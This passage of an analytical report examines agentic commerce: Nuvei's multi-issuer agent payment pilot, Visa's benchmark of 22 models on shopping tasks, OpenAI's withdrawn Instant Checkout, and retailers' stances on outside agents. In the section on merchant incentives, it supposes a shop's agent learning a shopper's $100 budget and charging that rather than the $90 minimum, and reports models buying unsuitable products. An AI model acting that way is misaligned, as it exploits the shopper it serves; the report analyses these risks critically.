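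It is unclear whether the shopper in the payment test had seen the product. Nuvei's emphasis on limits suggests the shopper had not, while PYMNTS's phrase "before automated checkout" is weak evidence that the shopper had.

The companies' wording also became stronger. In Nuvei's release of 2 July, Fayer spoke of AI "initiating purchases". In Arvato's release 12 days later, he used an almost identical sentence but said "completing purchases". A comment from Ralph Hürlemann, the founder of Kings and Priests, changed in the same way. Neither company reported another test in between. "Initiating" is the safer description because it leaves room for a person to approve the purchase.

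### Whose agent it was

Nuvei's announcement refers to "a merchant's AI agent", and the merchant was Kings and Priests. In the webinar, Triviño said Nuvei went "one step further by developing our own agent" to get the proof of concept ready sooner. By Triviño's account, then, Nuvei, which sells the payment service, made at least part of the merchant's agent.

This is not necessarily a contradiction, because an agent that runs on another company's software can still belong to the merchant if it carries the merchant's brand, sells its products and leaves it in charge of the customer relationship. Shops commonly use website and checkout software that other companies wrote, and customers still think of the shop as the merchant's. Nuvei uses roughly this standard on a microsite about payments by agents, where it says that the agent ran on Arvato's platform for Kings and Priests and that the brand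 kept the customer relationship. A few paragraphs later, Nuvei calls this "the merchant's own platform".

It is also unclear whether Nuvei built the shopping agent itself, which found the product and dealt with the shopper, or a payment agent that a shopping agent on Arvato's platform could call. Triviño did not say which, but Moos's description of Arvato's role fits the second possibility, as does Nuvei's plan to sell a payment layer that other agents can use.

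It is also unclear where the shopper used the agent. Fayer said the test "starts inside a merchant's own experience". Hürlemann, in Arvato's release, was struck by the possibility of selling to consumers who never visit the brand's site. These statements could both be true if the agent ran in an app or a messaging channel, although Hürlemann may have been talking about the future.

The payment test therefore gives Sinha's case only limited support. It backs the claim that a merchant can offer an agent with help from a payment company and a systems integrator, but it does not show that a fashion brand could build one by itself or that trying would be worth the money.

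The test also required little trust between companies, because nobody had to decide whether to trust software from a company they didn't know. The agent at Kings and Priests was supposed to be the merchant's own, and Nuvei both helped make it and processed its payments.

Visa has a separate tool for that problem, the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets approved agents identify themselves to merchants. Visa introduced it partly because shops' defences against bots can block legitimate agents. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, the protocol builds on a web standard for signing messages, so a merchant can check who sent a request. FX News Group's *Nuvei supports Visa Trusted Agent Protocol* reports that Nuvei backed the protocol at its launch. None of the partners has said that the July test used it, and a merchant would have little need for it to recognise its own agent.

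### What the test showed

Trache said the pilot involved real consumers, cards, banks and a real agent, and that a real merchant completed the purchase. Albu (2026), who covered the webinar for The Paypers, also stressed that it was not a mock-up. Three companies and a merchant have publicly backed this account, and other companies have reported similar payments, so there is little reason to doubt it.

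The test is useful mainly because several issuers took part. Trache said the partners already knew an agent could make a single payment. They wanted to see how banks in different countries, under different regulations, would handle one. Issuers in at least three countries approved payments that an agent had started, and the money moved over the existing card network. A merchant can infer that such payments don't require a new network.

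Nuvei and its partners have not published enough data to show how reliably the payments work. They have not disclosed the number of purchases or shoppers, the value of the orders, the share of payments that failed, or any figures on disputes, returns, fraud or the effect on sales. Trache said that real tests turn up new points of friction but did not name any from this one.

The missing count matters even if every payment succeeded. Suppose each of the six issuers approved one payment. A system that fails 39% of the time would still complete six independent payments about one time in 20, so six successes could not rule out a failure rate that no shop would accept. By the same standard, 60 successes out of 60 would rule out failure rates above about 5%.

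Albu concluded that the pilot mattered partly because its mandate system was built to last through the whole life of a transaction. The partners may have designed it that way, but none of them has described a return or dispute that relied on the mandate. They could have tested this by having a shopper dispute an order that exceeded the limit, then checking whether the shop, Nuvei and the issuer could all find the same record.

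The pilot also ran in what Trache called a "controlled but still live environment", which was not open to all cards. "Live" here means that the payment used real money, not that the service was available to every Kings and Priests customer. Nuvei said afterwards that it was working with Visa and the issuers to scale the capabilities "toward production".

### Whether it was a first

Nuvei's claims that the test was a first vary in scope. Its website links to an article about "Europe's first autonomous agent payment". Its microsite more narrowly calls the test the first agentic payment authorised across multiple issuing partners in Europe, and its press release further limits the claim to purchases made inside the agent on Visa's network. In the webinar, Triviño more cautiously called it one of the industry's first real proofs of concept.

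The broadest claim is wrong on any ordinary reading. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Santander Complete EU's First Agentic Payment* reported a live payment on 2 March, four months before Nuvei's. It used Mastercard Agent Pay, which lets agents pay within limits that consumers set beforehand, according to Digital Watch's *Santander and Mastercard complete Europe's first AI agent payment*. By mid-March, Santander had also completed a Visa purchase, in which an agent used a Spanish card to buy a book. PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments* describes that payment as needing no manual input from the consumer. If so, it was more autonomous than Nuvei's test, which kept shopper approval.

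Nuvei was not the first with a merchant agent either. On 2 June, Mastercard (2026) announced a purchase by an ING customer from a merchant in the Netherlands, with the French company Worldline processing the payment. The customer was looking for an anniversary present, and the merchant's agent found concert tickets within the budget, presented a selection and paid only after the customer had explicitly approved. ING could tell from identifiers in the payment that an agent was involved. Mastercard's account is more informative than Nuvei's on these points, although Mastercard also has a product to promote.

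Worldline (2026) announced a similar payment on Visa's network on the same day as Nuvei. A shopper in Germany told a merchant's agent what to buy and when, and the agent found a product. The shopper then confirmed the purchase with a Visa passkey and a biometric check before ING authorised it. This is the closest comparison to Nuvei's test, and Worldline describes the order of events much more clearly, but only one issuer took part. That day CaixaBank (2026), a Spanish bank, also announced its first agent payment with Visa, which used real card data and the merchant's existing systems.

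Nuvei's narrowest claim may still be true, because none of these announcements describes payments inside a merchant's agent with cards from several issuers on Visa's network. Arvato says that an AI agent completed a whole transaction within its own environment "for the first time". That is harder to accept because it isn't limited to Europe or to Visa. Shoppers could already pay for Instacart groceries inside ChatGPT, so whether Arvato is right depends on how much of the purchase the agent completed by itself.

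Visa's announcement about its wider programme matters more for the dispute over whose agent merchants should back. Visa said agents were buying directly from independent merchants, including the travel company lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers. The merchants recognised the agents using the Trusted Agent Protocol and a directory of agents, which suggests that many were outside agents. With 31 issuers, this trial was broader than the one at Kings and Priests. Visa gave no failure rates either, but the payment test doesn't show that a merchant's own agent would be better at getting a payment through than someone else's.

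## Visa's benchmark and what it implies for merchant agents

Visa's benchmark measures whether an AI model can find out what a shopper needs and then decide correctly whether to buy, whereas Nuvei's payment test checked whether an agent could pay.

### How the benchmark works

Visa tested 22 models from 12 AI labs on 15 shopping tasks, and each model attempted every task three times. Roberts reported that the tasks involved only televisions, laptops and a hair appliance. Another AI agent acted as the shopper. It had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them, so the model had to draw out the rest in conversation.

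In one task, a shopper asks for help choosing a new television, mentioning a relative's brand recommendation and their own membership with a third-party supplier, but no budget. According to Visa's and Roberts's descriptions, the television must work with a child's games console, come with a 30-day return window, and support Dolby Vision and HDR10+, two formats for high-contrast video. The family needs HDR10+ for its own videos.

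A model could settle on the relative's brand too quickly and buy a popular set. It would do better to first have the shopper specify a budget, what the family watches, and what they will plug into the television.

To pass, a model has to uncover every requirement Visa set for the task and then make the right decision, which is to buy a product that fits or to decline if nothing does. A model that picks a suitable television without learning about the console fails, because Visa wanted to exclude lucky guesses. Visa says no earlier benchmark for agentic commerce required both full discovery and a correct decision.

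This is a strict rule. If a task has five hidden needs and a model has a 90% chance of uncovering each one, it will uncover all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). It will therefore fail about two tasks in five, even if it never chooses a bad product. A model can learn most of what a shopper wants and still have a pass rate near 59%.

### The 990 runs

With 22 models, 15 tasks and three attempts, there were 990 runs. The models passed 57.2% of them. Visa also reported that 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase, which gives roughly these totals:

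| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 566 | 57% |
| Failed and bought something | 229 | 23% |
| Failed and bought nothing | 195 | 20% |

Visa's 23% figure combines purchases that didn't meet the shopper's requirements with purchases that a model made before it had uncovered all of those requirements. Some of the hasty purchases may have suited the shopper by luck, so the share of unsuitable purchases is at most 23%. Visa's announcement doesn't break the figure down.

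Runs that ended without a purchase harm the shopper less, since the shopper still has the money, but some of them were probably lost sales for the merchant. Roberts reported that many agents either bought the wrong product or failed to suggest anything suitable.

Each model made 45 attempts. The best models passed 37 (82.2%) and the worst passed 13 (28.9%). In Roberts's account, a version of Google's Gemini tied for first place with Meta's Muse Wonder. A Claude agent came third with 76% and an OpenAI agent sixth with 64%. First and third place were only three attempts apart, which is too small a gap to show which model shops better.

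The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Asking more questions probably does lead to better purchases, but Visa's rule makes some of the gap inevitable, because a model that misses a need fails the run no matter what it buys. Separating the two effects would require data on how often the chosen product was suitable, regardless of what the model had asked.

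More expensive models also did better. The five with the highest average cost per run passed 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest. Because the cost covers the whole run, models that ask more questions tend to cost more, so some of the expensive models' advantage may come from talking to the shopper for longer.

Slightly different figures appeared in Taiwan a week later. 蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, reported an overall pass rate of 56.6%. The matching failure rate of 43.4% is also in the headline of 三立新聞網's *Visa首創業界 「AI智慧購物評測」* (2026), so the figure is unlikely to be one outlet's misprint. The difference is about six runs out of 990, and the best and worst scores are the same in both versions.

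### Why the models were inconsistent, but less so than chance

The 22 models and 15 tasks make 330 model-task pairs. The model passed all three attempts in 34.2% of the pairs, or about 113.

That is lower than the overall pass rate, but almost twice what chance would predict. If every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of success, a model would pass three in a row only 18.7% of the time (0.572 × 0.572 × 0.572).

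The reason is that the chance of success varies. For example, a top model has a pass rate of 82.2% and the bottom one has a rate of 28.9%, for an average of 55.6%. A model with that average rate would pass three in a row 17% of the time. But the top model would do so 56% of the time and the bottom one 2% of the time, for an average of 29%.

Differences between models are only part of the explanation. Given the scores Roberts reported for the leading models, those differences could have raised the expected figure to 25% at most. The rest must come largely from the tasks, with each model passing some much more reliably than others. A merchant could therefore test an agent on the products it sells and restrict the agent to the purchases it handles well.

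The models were also inconsistent. The 113 perfect pairs account for 339 of the 566 passes. The other 227 passes belong to pairs with no more than two passes each, so there must be at least 114 such pairs. In more than a third of all pairs, therefore, a model both passed and failed the same task, and 40% of the passes came from a model that failed the same task on another attempt. A merchant that watches its agent sell one television correctly can infer little about how it will treat the next customer.

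### What the first round left out

The first round stopped at the decision to buy. A model that passed could still have failed to complete the order on a real website, so 57.2% doesn't measure how often shopping trips would succeed from start to finish. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told Roberts that finding the right product is just one element of agentic commerce. Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement to the benchmark, along with more scenarios and product types.

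The choice of products probably made the tasks harder than much everyday shopping. Televisions and laptops have many specifications, and people buy them too rarely to know which specifications matter. The results provide almost no evidence about routine purchases like Moos's refill of pet food, where the customer has already chosen the product and there is little left to find out.

Simulated shoppers may also behave differently from real ones. A real customer who wants a television may lose patience after the sixth question, or see a picture and realise that the set is too wide for the wall. Simulation lets researchers repeat the same conversation many times, which is necessary for measuring consistency, but a model that does well in these tests could still annoy real customers.

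A human score would help too. Visa lets anyone take the test online but doesn't report in its announcement how people did. The models would look quite good if experienced shop assistants uncovered every need and made the right decision in 60% of cases, but a score of 95% would give a merchant reason to keep the assistants.

In its announcement, Visa asks whether agents are unready for commerce and answers "No", citing the 82.2% that the best models achieved. It names consistency and reliability as the remaining problems.

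Two months earlier, Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, had been more confident. In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (2026), he wrote that the obstacle to letting AI buy things was "not a question of AI model capabilities", because AI could already find products and navigate online shops quite well. He thought the challenge was to make agentic commerce secure, permissioned and reliable. The benchmark doesn't flatly contradict this, since a model that is good at finding televisions may still fail to find out which one a family needs. But a model that misses the games console has a capability problem, and better payment security won't fix it. Visa sells payment security, so it has an interest in merchants worrying about security rather than capability.

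### Whether a merchant agent would do better

Visa compared models with one another and did not compare merchant agents with outside ones, so its benchmark does not directly test Sinha's position. The general-purpose models failed 43% of the time. A merchant's own agent might do better because it knows the shop's products and can see what customers bought before, but that depends on why the models failed.

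The reasons to expect fewer failures apply mostly to an assistant on the shop's own website, which questions shoppers itself, as the models in the benchmark did. A merchant agent that answers requests from ChatGPT learns the shopper's needs only through ChatGPT. If ChatGPT never asked about the console, the merchant's agent can at best prompt it to ask the shopper.

Sometimes an agent makes a bad decision because the shop hasn't published the product information it needs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page lists a nightly rate, including a mandatory charge, but doesn't mention tax, so the agent can't tell from the page whether the stay fits the budget. The resort's own agent could look up the tax and answer.

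But the resort could solve this for every agent by adding a line to its page, and it is unclear how many of the benchmark's failures were of this kind. Visa's descriptions emphasize needs that the models didn't uncover, and an agent can't learn from even the best catalogue that a customer's child has a games console.

A merchant's experience of selling might help its agent more than the merchant's data does. A television shop knows which questions its staff ask and which oversights lead to returns. It can give its agent a checklist covering budget, consoles, video formats and return period, and run the agent through a few hundred practice conversations. An outside agent has to handle products ranging from televisions to tax software, so its makers are less likely to have done this for any one of them. They might well do it for televisions, because so many people buy them. The merchant's advantage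 should be greater if it sells something fewer people buy, such as church organs.

**Knowledge of the customer.** *EComAgentBench* (2026), another test of shopping agents, spreads the shopper's needs across the original request, a customer profile and the answers to clarifying questions. A merchant's records could serve as the profile. If the television shop sold the family their console, the shop's agent could check compatibility without asking which console they own.

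But the shop has no such record of a first-time visitor, and few people buy enough electronics from one shop to leave a detailed history. An outside assistant that stores months of conversations might also have details about the console, the family videos and the budget. The shop's records would be most useful for things people buy often, like groceries and pet food, which involve fewer hidden needs.

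A merchant agent can run on a model from one of the labs whose models Visa tested. Elogic Commerce, an e-commerce agency, describes a blueprint from Anthropic for building merchant agents on Claude. A shop that used the Claude model from the benchmark would start with a model that failed about a quarter of its attempts. The shop's data and checklist might lower that failure rate, but its agent could still fail to ask a question for the same reasons as any other agent on that model.

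The merchant can choose the model. The gap between the top of the ranking and the average is 25 percentage points, so a shop that chooses carefully could gain a good deal before adding any data of its own. But an outside agent could run on the same model, so this would be an argument for using a good model rather than for building an agent.

### The reason to sell

Unlike the models in Visa's benchmark, a merchant's agent works for a business that gains from a sale. This difference matters most when the right decision is to buy nothing.

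A shop's own agent will face that decision more often. Suppose, for illustration, that any one shop has a 60% chance of stocking a television that meets all of a family's needs. An agent restricted to one shop should then decline 40% of the time. An agent that can search five such shops, with independent stock, should decline only when all five lack a suitable television, which happens about 1% of the time. The shop's agent should therefore decline far more often, but its owner loses money when it does. The shopper in Visa's television task also mentions a membership. If it entitled the family to a better deal elsewhere, a loyal adviser would tell them, but a shop's agent would have little reason to.

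Models seem too ready to buy even without such an incentive. In the benchmark, more than half of the failures ended in a purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) likewise found that current models often commit to purchases when people would not want them to. The paper argues that the decision to buy should depend not just on liking the product but also on how well the evidence supports the purchase, whether the shopper can reverse it, what it costs and how urgent it is.

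The researchers tested a simple check on whether the evidence justified a purchase. It reduced the excess buying in some conditions and interrupted the shopper much less than asking for confirmation every time. People also differ in how much evidence they require, and a few examples labelled by a person identified that person's threshold better than any choice of prompt or model they tested. A merchant could collect such examples from regular customers, but it would then have to set the check strictly enough to lose some sales, which its managers may not want to do.

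Merchants will probably look at other numbers. According to Elogic Commerce, Anthropic reports that agents built with Claude produced shopping carts up to 35% larger and made shoppers 60% more likely to complete a purchase. These are a vendor's own figures, and even if accurate, they measure something different from Visa's pass rate. Adding an unnecessary soundbar to a television order makes the cart larger, and a sale that should not have happened still counts as a completed purchase.

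Returns limit the temptation, because a shop that sells a family the wrong television may have to collect it, refund the price and resell an opened box. In Tannenbaum's trial, revenue rose but returns did not. Returns are a weaker restraint for cheap goods that people don't bother to send back, and for products that are merely worse or more expensive than a competitor's.

A merchant agent could pass Visa's test and still serve the shopper badly. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) describes the purchase of a grinder in which the buyer's agent may pay up to $100, the merchant's agent may not accept less than $90, and each agent keeps its limit private. A shopper who talks directly to the shop's assistant has no buyer's agent to keep the limit private. The assistant asks about the budget, as Visa's rule requires, and learns that the shopper will pay $100. If it then charges $100, the grinder still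 meets every requirement, including the budget, but the shopper pays $10 more than the shop's minimum.

Merchants may not do this. Most shops display fixed prices, and a reputation for charging people whatever they admit they can afford would be hard to lose. But because merchants could do it, a high score on a test of product choice would not be enough to show that a merchant agent is good for its customers.

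### A comparison that would decide it

Visa tested different models on the same tasks, while *Get In, Decide, Prove* gives the agent the same task on different merchant websites. To find out whether merchant agents avoid the failures in the benchmark, a researcher would have to keep the tasks and the model the same and vary whom the agent works for and what it knows.

One way to separate the effect of a merchant's information from the effect of its motive would be to run the same model in three versions. The first would act for the shopper, using only the product data that shops publish. The second would also act for the shopper but would have one merchant's live stock, sales checklist and customer records. The third would have the same information but work for the merchant, with a real shop's sales targets. If the second version did better than the first, the difference would show how much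 the merchant's information helps. If the third did worse than the second, the difference would show how much working for the merchant worsens the result.

All three would need the same simulated shoppers, both returning and new. In a fair number of the tasks, the merchant should have nothing suitable, or another shop should have something clearly better. A merchant agent is most likely to go wrong in these cases, and a single pass rate could hide those failures. Besides applying Visa's rule, the researcher should record what the shopper paid and whether the product suited them, and count bad purchases separately from missed sales.

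The test would also need more than 45 runs per version. A researcher would need about 370 independent conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 57% to 67% at the usual level of statistical significance. Three attempts at the same task are not independent, so most of these conversations would have to be about different tasks.

Simulated shoppers can't return products, so a merchant would then want a trial with real ones. It could randomly assign visitors to its own agent or to a neutral one running on the same model, then measure how many purchases were returned within 30 days and how many customers bought again within a year. If the merchant's agent sold more without more returns and kept more customers, the benefit of the shop's knowledge would have outweighed the harm from its motive to sell. If it sold more but fewer customers bought again,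 the merchant would have gained revenue by damaging the customer relationship that Nuvei and Arvato say a merchant agent protects.

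## The argument for selling through outside agents

The case for selling through outside agents rests on the expectation that most shoppers will ask ChatGPT rather than a shop's own agent, which has little reason to compare the shop with its competitors. Someone who wants a jacket could ask ChatGPT once instead of giving a size and budget to twenty shops' agents and comparing the answers. If most people do this, an agent on a shop's website will mostly serve people who have already chosen the shop, so a merchant that wants new customers must make it easy for other companies' agents to find and buy its products.

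Stripe has given one of the fullest versions of this case. Like Ben Gal, it expects agents to ignore attractive websites and skip shops whose product data they can't read. It sees this as an opportunity, because a shop can make the sale by meeting the shopper's price, delivery date and other conditions. Etsy, a marketplace for small businesses, had a similar reason for letting ChatGPT users buy from its sellers. Rafe Colburn, its chief product and technology officer, said Etsy's job was to "remove barriers for shoppers" so they could discover its sellers' items, according to Customer Experience Dive. Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops, promised its merchants sales inside ChatGPT with "no links or no redirects", according to Retail Systems' *Direct purchases come to ChatGPT with Etsy and Shopify integration*. All three companies earn money when merchants sell more through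 their systems.

The argument is strongest for small merchants. Suppose a shop sells $300,000 of goods online a year at a 20% profit margin. If its own agent raised revenue by 10%, as the sales agent in Tannenbaum's trial did, the shop would earn an extra $6,000 a year before paying for the agent. The gain can't grow much unless more people visit the shop. Outside agents can bring in people who have never heard of it, and one set of clean product data can serve many agents. In PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026), 45% of consumers who shop with AI had bought from a retailer they had never tried before. Some of them would have found a new shop anyway, but the figure is encouraging for little-known shops.

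Clean data is less of an advantage once every competitor has it. Stripe describes agents that check several sellers' prices for the same product and send the order to the cheapest, fastest or best-stocked seller. A small shop that stocks the same trainers as fifty others may then become visible to shoppers' agents but still lose the sale on price. The case for outside agents is better for a shop that makes its own jackets, because no other seller can undercut it on the same product.

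### Instant Checkout

OpenAI tested the idea when it launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), a US user who asked for running shoes under $100 would see products from across the web. If a product supported Instant Checkout, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the order, address and payment without leaving the conversation. ChatGPT sent the order to the merchant, which could accept or decline it. If it accepted, the merchant took the payment through its usual provider and shipped the goods.

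At launch, shoppers could use the feature to buy one item at a time from Etsy sellers in the US. OpenAI said that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon".

Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI called the fee small, and reporters had confirmed by January that it was 4%, according to Nuvei's *OpenAI tried to checkout. It almost did it* (2026), which puts Amazon's fee at 8% to 15%. For a shop with a 20% margin, 4% of the price is a fifth of the profit. The shop loses that fifth when the customer would have come anyway, but if it would otherwise have missed the sale, the remaining four-fifths is extra profit.

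OpenAI said that products with Instant Checkout got no preference in ChatGPT's results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked those merchants partly on whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. A merchant selling trainers that others also stocked therefore had a reason to sign up and pay the fee, even if it preferred its own checkout. Ben Gal and Moos worry about this kind of power when they call outside agents gatekeepers.

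Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said that only about a dozen of its merchants were using the AI tools, TechRound reported. He said that Shopify was waiting for the AI companies to "open the doors" and expected thousands more merchants within weeks. Nuvei cites data from the research company Forrester in which only 8% of people familiar with Instant Checkout had bought something with it. Many of the others may not have found what they wanted because so few shops were taking part.

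In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the feature and dropped the fee. Shoppers would instead complete purchases in merchants' own apps, which connect to ChatGPT. According to TechRound, OpenAI had found that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. OpenAI kept product search in ChatGPT and continued to work with Stripe on ACP, the protocol behind Instant Checkout.

### Walmart's comparison

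Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout since November, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart: ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than website*. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive vice president, told WIRED in March that the purchase rate inside ChatGPT was a third of the rate among shoppers who clicked through to Walmart's website. PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* calls this one of the first hard performance figures from a major retailer.

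Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 shoppers who clicked through bought something, and that each order was worth $50. Walmart would take $1,500 from them. The same number of shoppers inside ChatGPT would place 10 orders, worth $500 in total. Walmart would lose $1,000 in sales, far more than the $20 it would pay for OpenAI's 4% fee.

However, this was not a randomised experiment, and people who click through to a shop may already be more determined to buy than those who see a button in a conversation. The limit of one item per order also handicapped Walmart in particular, because many of its customers want a basket of groceries. A fairer test would have shown the same products to two random groups of ChatGPT users, giving one group the button and the other a link to the website.

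Walmart's result may not apply to small shops either. Millions of Americans know Walmart's checkout and have an account with a saved card. A shopper who has just discovered a jacket maker through ChatGPT may trust ChatGPT's checkout more than the jacket maker's. The in-chat button could therefore have helped that shop even if it hurt Walmart.

### Why both sides can claim the result

Advocates of merchant agents can point out that Walmart sold more on its own site and that OpenAI changed the arrangement within six months. Such changes are a risk for any merchant that builds its business around another company's agent. Advocates of outside agents can reply that both groups of Walmart's shoppers started in ChatGPT. Walmart compared two places to pay, so its figures aren't evidence that shoppers would rather begin with Walmart's own agent.

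Nuvei concluded that payments are harder than they look from outside and that merchants need a good payment partner, a conclusion that suits its business. Chris Jones of the payments consultancy PSE Consulting told TechRound that solving payments alone would not be enough. He cited a report by Adyen, a competitor of Nuvei, based partly on insights from more than 200 large merchants. The report identified five obstacles: competing protocols, product data that machines can't use well, old company software, unclear liability, and the work of connecting thousands of merchants.

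A merchant that builds its own agent avoids the last of these problems, and also the first as long as the agent sells only to the merchant's own visitors. The merchant would still need good product data and software that can report what is in stock, so some of the problems that held back Instant Checkout would also affect a merchant's own agent.

The apps that replaced Instant Checkout let a merchant put its own agent inside an outside one, so the two positions overlap. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). In March, the cosmetics retailer Sephora was launching a ChatGPT app with its loyalty programme and personal recommendations, and planned to add a checkout later, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid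 mixed results* (2026).

An agent placed there can reach people who never visit the merchant's website. But Gemini still determines whether the Walmart product appears, and Sparky can do nothing until the shopper has picked it.

### Which agents merchants let in

Merchants also have to decide how to handle agents they did not invite. Meta launched a shopping agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon began blocking it 12 days later, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely, citing concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping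 AI agent* (2026).

An Amazon spokesperson told International Business Times that such apps should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison is reasonable, but Amazon also wants shoppers to use its own agent. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, gives a commercial reason for keeping outside agents away. Retailers like Amazon show visitors paid advertising and suggest extra purchases, and neither works well on an agent instructed to buy one kettle.

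Other companies have been more open:

- Tapestry, the owner of the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout.
- QVC, the television shopping company, lets agents complete purchases.
- Shopify welcomed Muse at about the time Amazon banned it.

Walmart allows outside agents under certain conditions. In October it announced the Agent Gateway, which connects agents such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse directly to its systems, and Agent Profiles, which let customers authorise individual agents. A customer can set a spending limit for an agent or require approval for every purchase, and can revoke its access at any time. The agents can't see card details, and Walmart can block any that break its rules, according to KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a Reuters report.

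Walmart has a practical reason to offer this connection, because agents are slow and make mistakes when they click through a website made for people. But the gateway began only as a trial version for companies and developers, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). By late 2026, Walmart had therefore committed itself to the idea but had little experience of how it works on a large scale.

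A merchant that opens its site to outside agents also has to tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's, a problem its own agent doesn't raise. Visa's Pavan HS discussed these problems in an October interview. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026) notes in its highlights that merchants still can't reliably recognise legitimate agents without weakening their fraud controls.

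Amazon's refusal does not seem to have hurt it much so far. In October, PYMNTS reported that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases still closed on Amazon's website. How broad this figure is remains unclear. In December, PYMNTS reported a similar but narrower finding, that more than half of those who use AI for research they once did on Amazon still buy there. If both figures describe the same people, they show that former Amazon browsers often still buy from Amazon, which is less surprising than Amazon winning most AI-assisted purchases of every kind.

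Amazon can block Muse because shoppers will go to Amazon anyway. If a small jacket maker blocked Muse, Muse's users would probably not come across it.

### What the protocols leave to the merchant

Much of the argument for merchants building their own agents is about control, but the main agent protocols leave merchants with more control than the word "gatekeeper" suggests.

With ACP, the protocol that OpenAI developed with Stripe, the merchant accepts or declines each order and remains the merchant of record. The merchant also chooses its payment provider and handles delivery, returns and customer support. OpenAI said that merchants already using Stripe could accept agents' payments by adding as little as one line of code. ACP's payment token works only for a specific merchant and amount.

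Google's UCP covers more of the purchase, from finding a product to service after the sale, and also keeps the retailer as merchant of record. Google launched it in January 2026, and Nuvei lists itself among more than 20 companies that helped develop it. UCP lets retailers put personalised messages, loyalty prompts and offers into the AI's conversation with the shopper, according to RetailWire. This answers part of Ben Gal's complaint that product data gives a merchant no control over its offer. In the running shoe example, a shop could use an ordinary pricing rule to offer the £130 shoe for £120. The shop would need a merchant agent only for harder tasks, such as asking what the shopper meant by Tuesday.

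AP2, also from Google, covers the mandates that record what the shopper authorised. It doesn't determine which products the merchant sells or at what price.

None of the three gives the merchant control over the ranking or the rest of the conversation. OpenAI said it would pass on only the information a merchant needed to complete the order, and only with the user's permission. That is good for the shopper's privacy, but it limits what the merchant learns about the customer, which justifies that part of Moos's worry about the customer relationship. The worry is less justified for deliveries, refunds and support, which the merchant still handles under ACP.

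The protocols also reduce, but don't remove, the risk of choosing the wrong platform. Shopify helps develop both ACP and UCP, which Nuvei describes as a hedge. OpenAI kept ACP after withdrawing Instant Checkout, so merchants' work on the protocol was not necessarily wasted.

### Traffic and sales in late 2026

Agent traffic is growing very fast from a small base. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reported in October that Cheq, a cybersecurity company that verifies shopping agents, had recorded a hundredfold increase over 45 days after the release of consumer agents such as Instinct and Muse, equivalent to doubling about every week. Agents were still a small fraction of total traffic, and the increase could have been from one visit in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Cheq also sells the checks that merchants would need if the growth continued.

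Shopify's figures cover a longer period and include orders. By April, AI-driven traffic to its stores was up sevenfold since January 2025 and orders attributed to AI were up elevenfold, according to Nuvei. If the two figures count the same kinds of visits, orders per visit rose by more than half (11 ÷ 7 = 1.57). So the growth isn't just idle browsing, although the multiples don't show how many orders there were.

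Walmart also found that people who arrived through AI shopping agents were more inclined to buy, and that many had already made up their minds, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026), published in December. This is good news for merchants that admit outside agents, but the agents may not have persuaded anyone. If ChatGPT answers all of undecided shoppers' questions and only decided shoppers go on to Walmart, Walmart's conversion rate rises even if its total sales don't.

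Retailers also have trouble connecting agents' visits to sales, as PYMNTS reported on 1 December. Suppose a shopper using a laptop asks ChatGPT about jackets, reads about a small shop, and that evening types the shop's address into a phone and buys one. The shop's software will probably record a direct visit and not link the sale to ChatGPT. An agent may also open pages at six shops to place one order, so five of them get more traffic but no sale.

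Headline totals for sales driven by AI agents depend on whether they include purchases that people made themselves after some help from AI. TechRound quotes Style Arcade, a company that sells software to fashion retailers, as reporting that AI agents drove $14.2 billion of online sales worldwide on Black Friday, $3 billion of it in the US. Few merchants let agents complete purchases, so most of that total must have come from purchases that people completed themselves.

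Forecasts have the same problem. Stripe cites research that agentic shoppers could account for up to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, while the consultancy McKinsey estimates that agents could "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of US retail revenue that year. Americans spent $340.2 billion online in the second quarter of 2026. McKinsey's range is about two-thirds to three-quarters of a year's online spending at that pace, which is plausible only if it includes many purchases that agents merely influenced.

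Even with perfect tracking, a merchant would not know whether the sales were additional. A regular customer who starts ordering the same coffee through Gemini increases the shop's AI sales but not its revenue. According to Digital Commerce 360, Danker sees value in agentic commerce that doesn't add sales, as long as it solves a problem for customers, and gave recurring purchases such as groceries as an example. That may be enough for Walmart, but a small shop paying a 4% fee on its regulars' orders would lose money.

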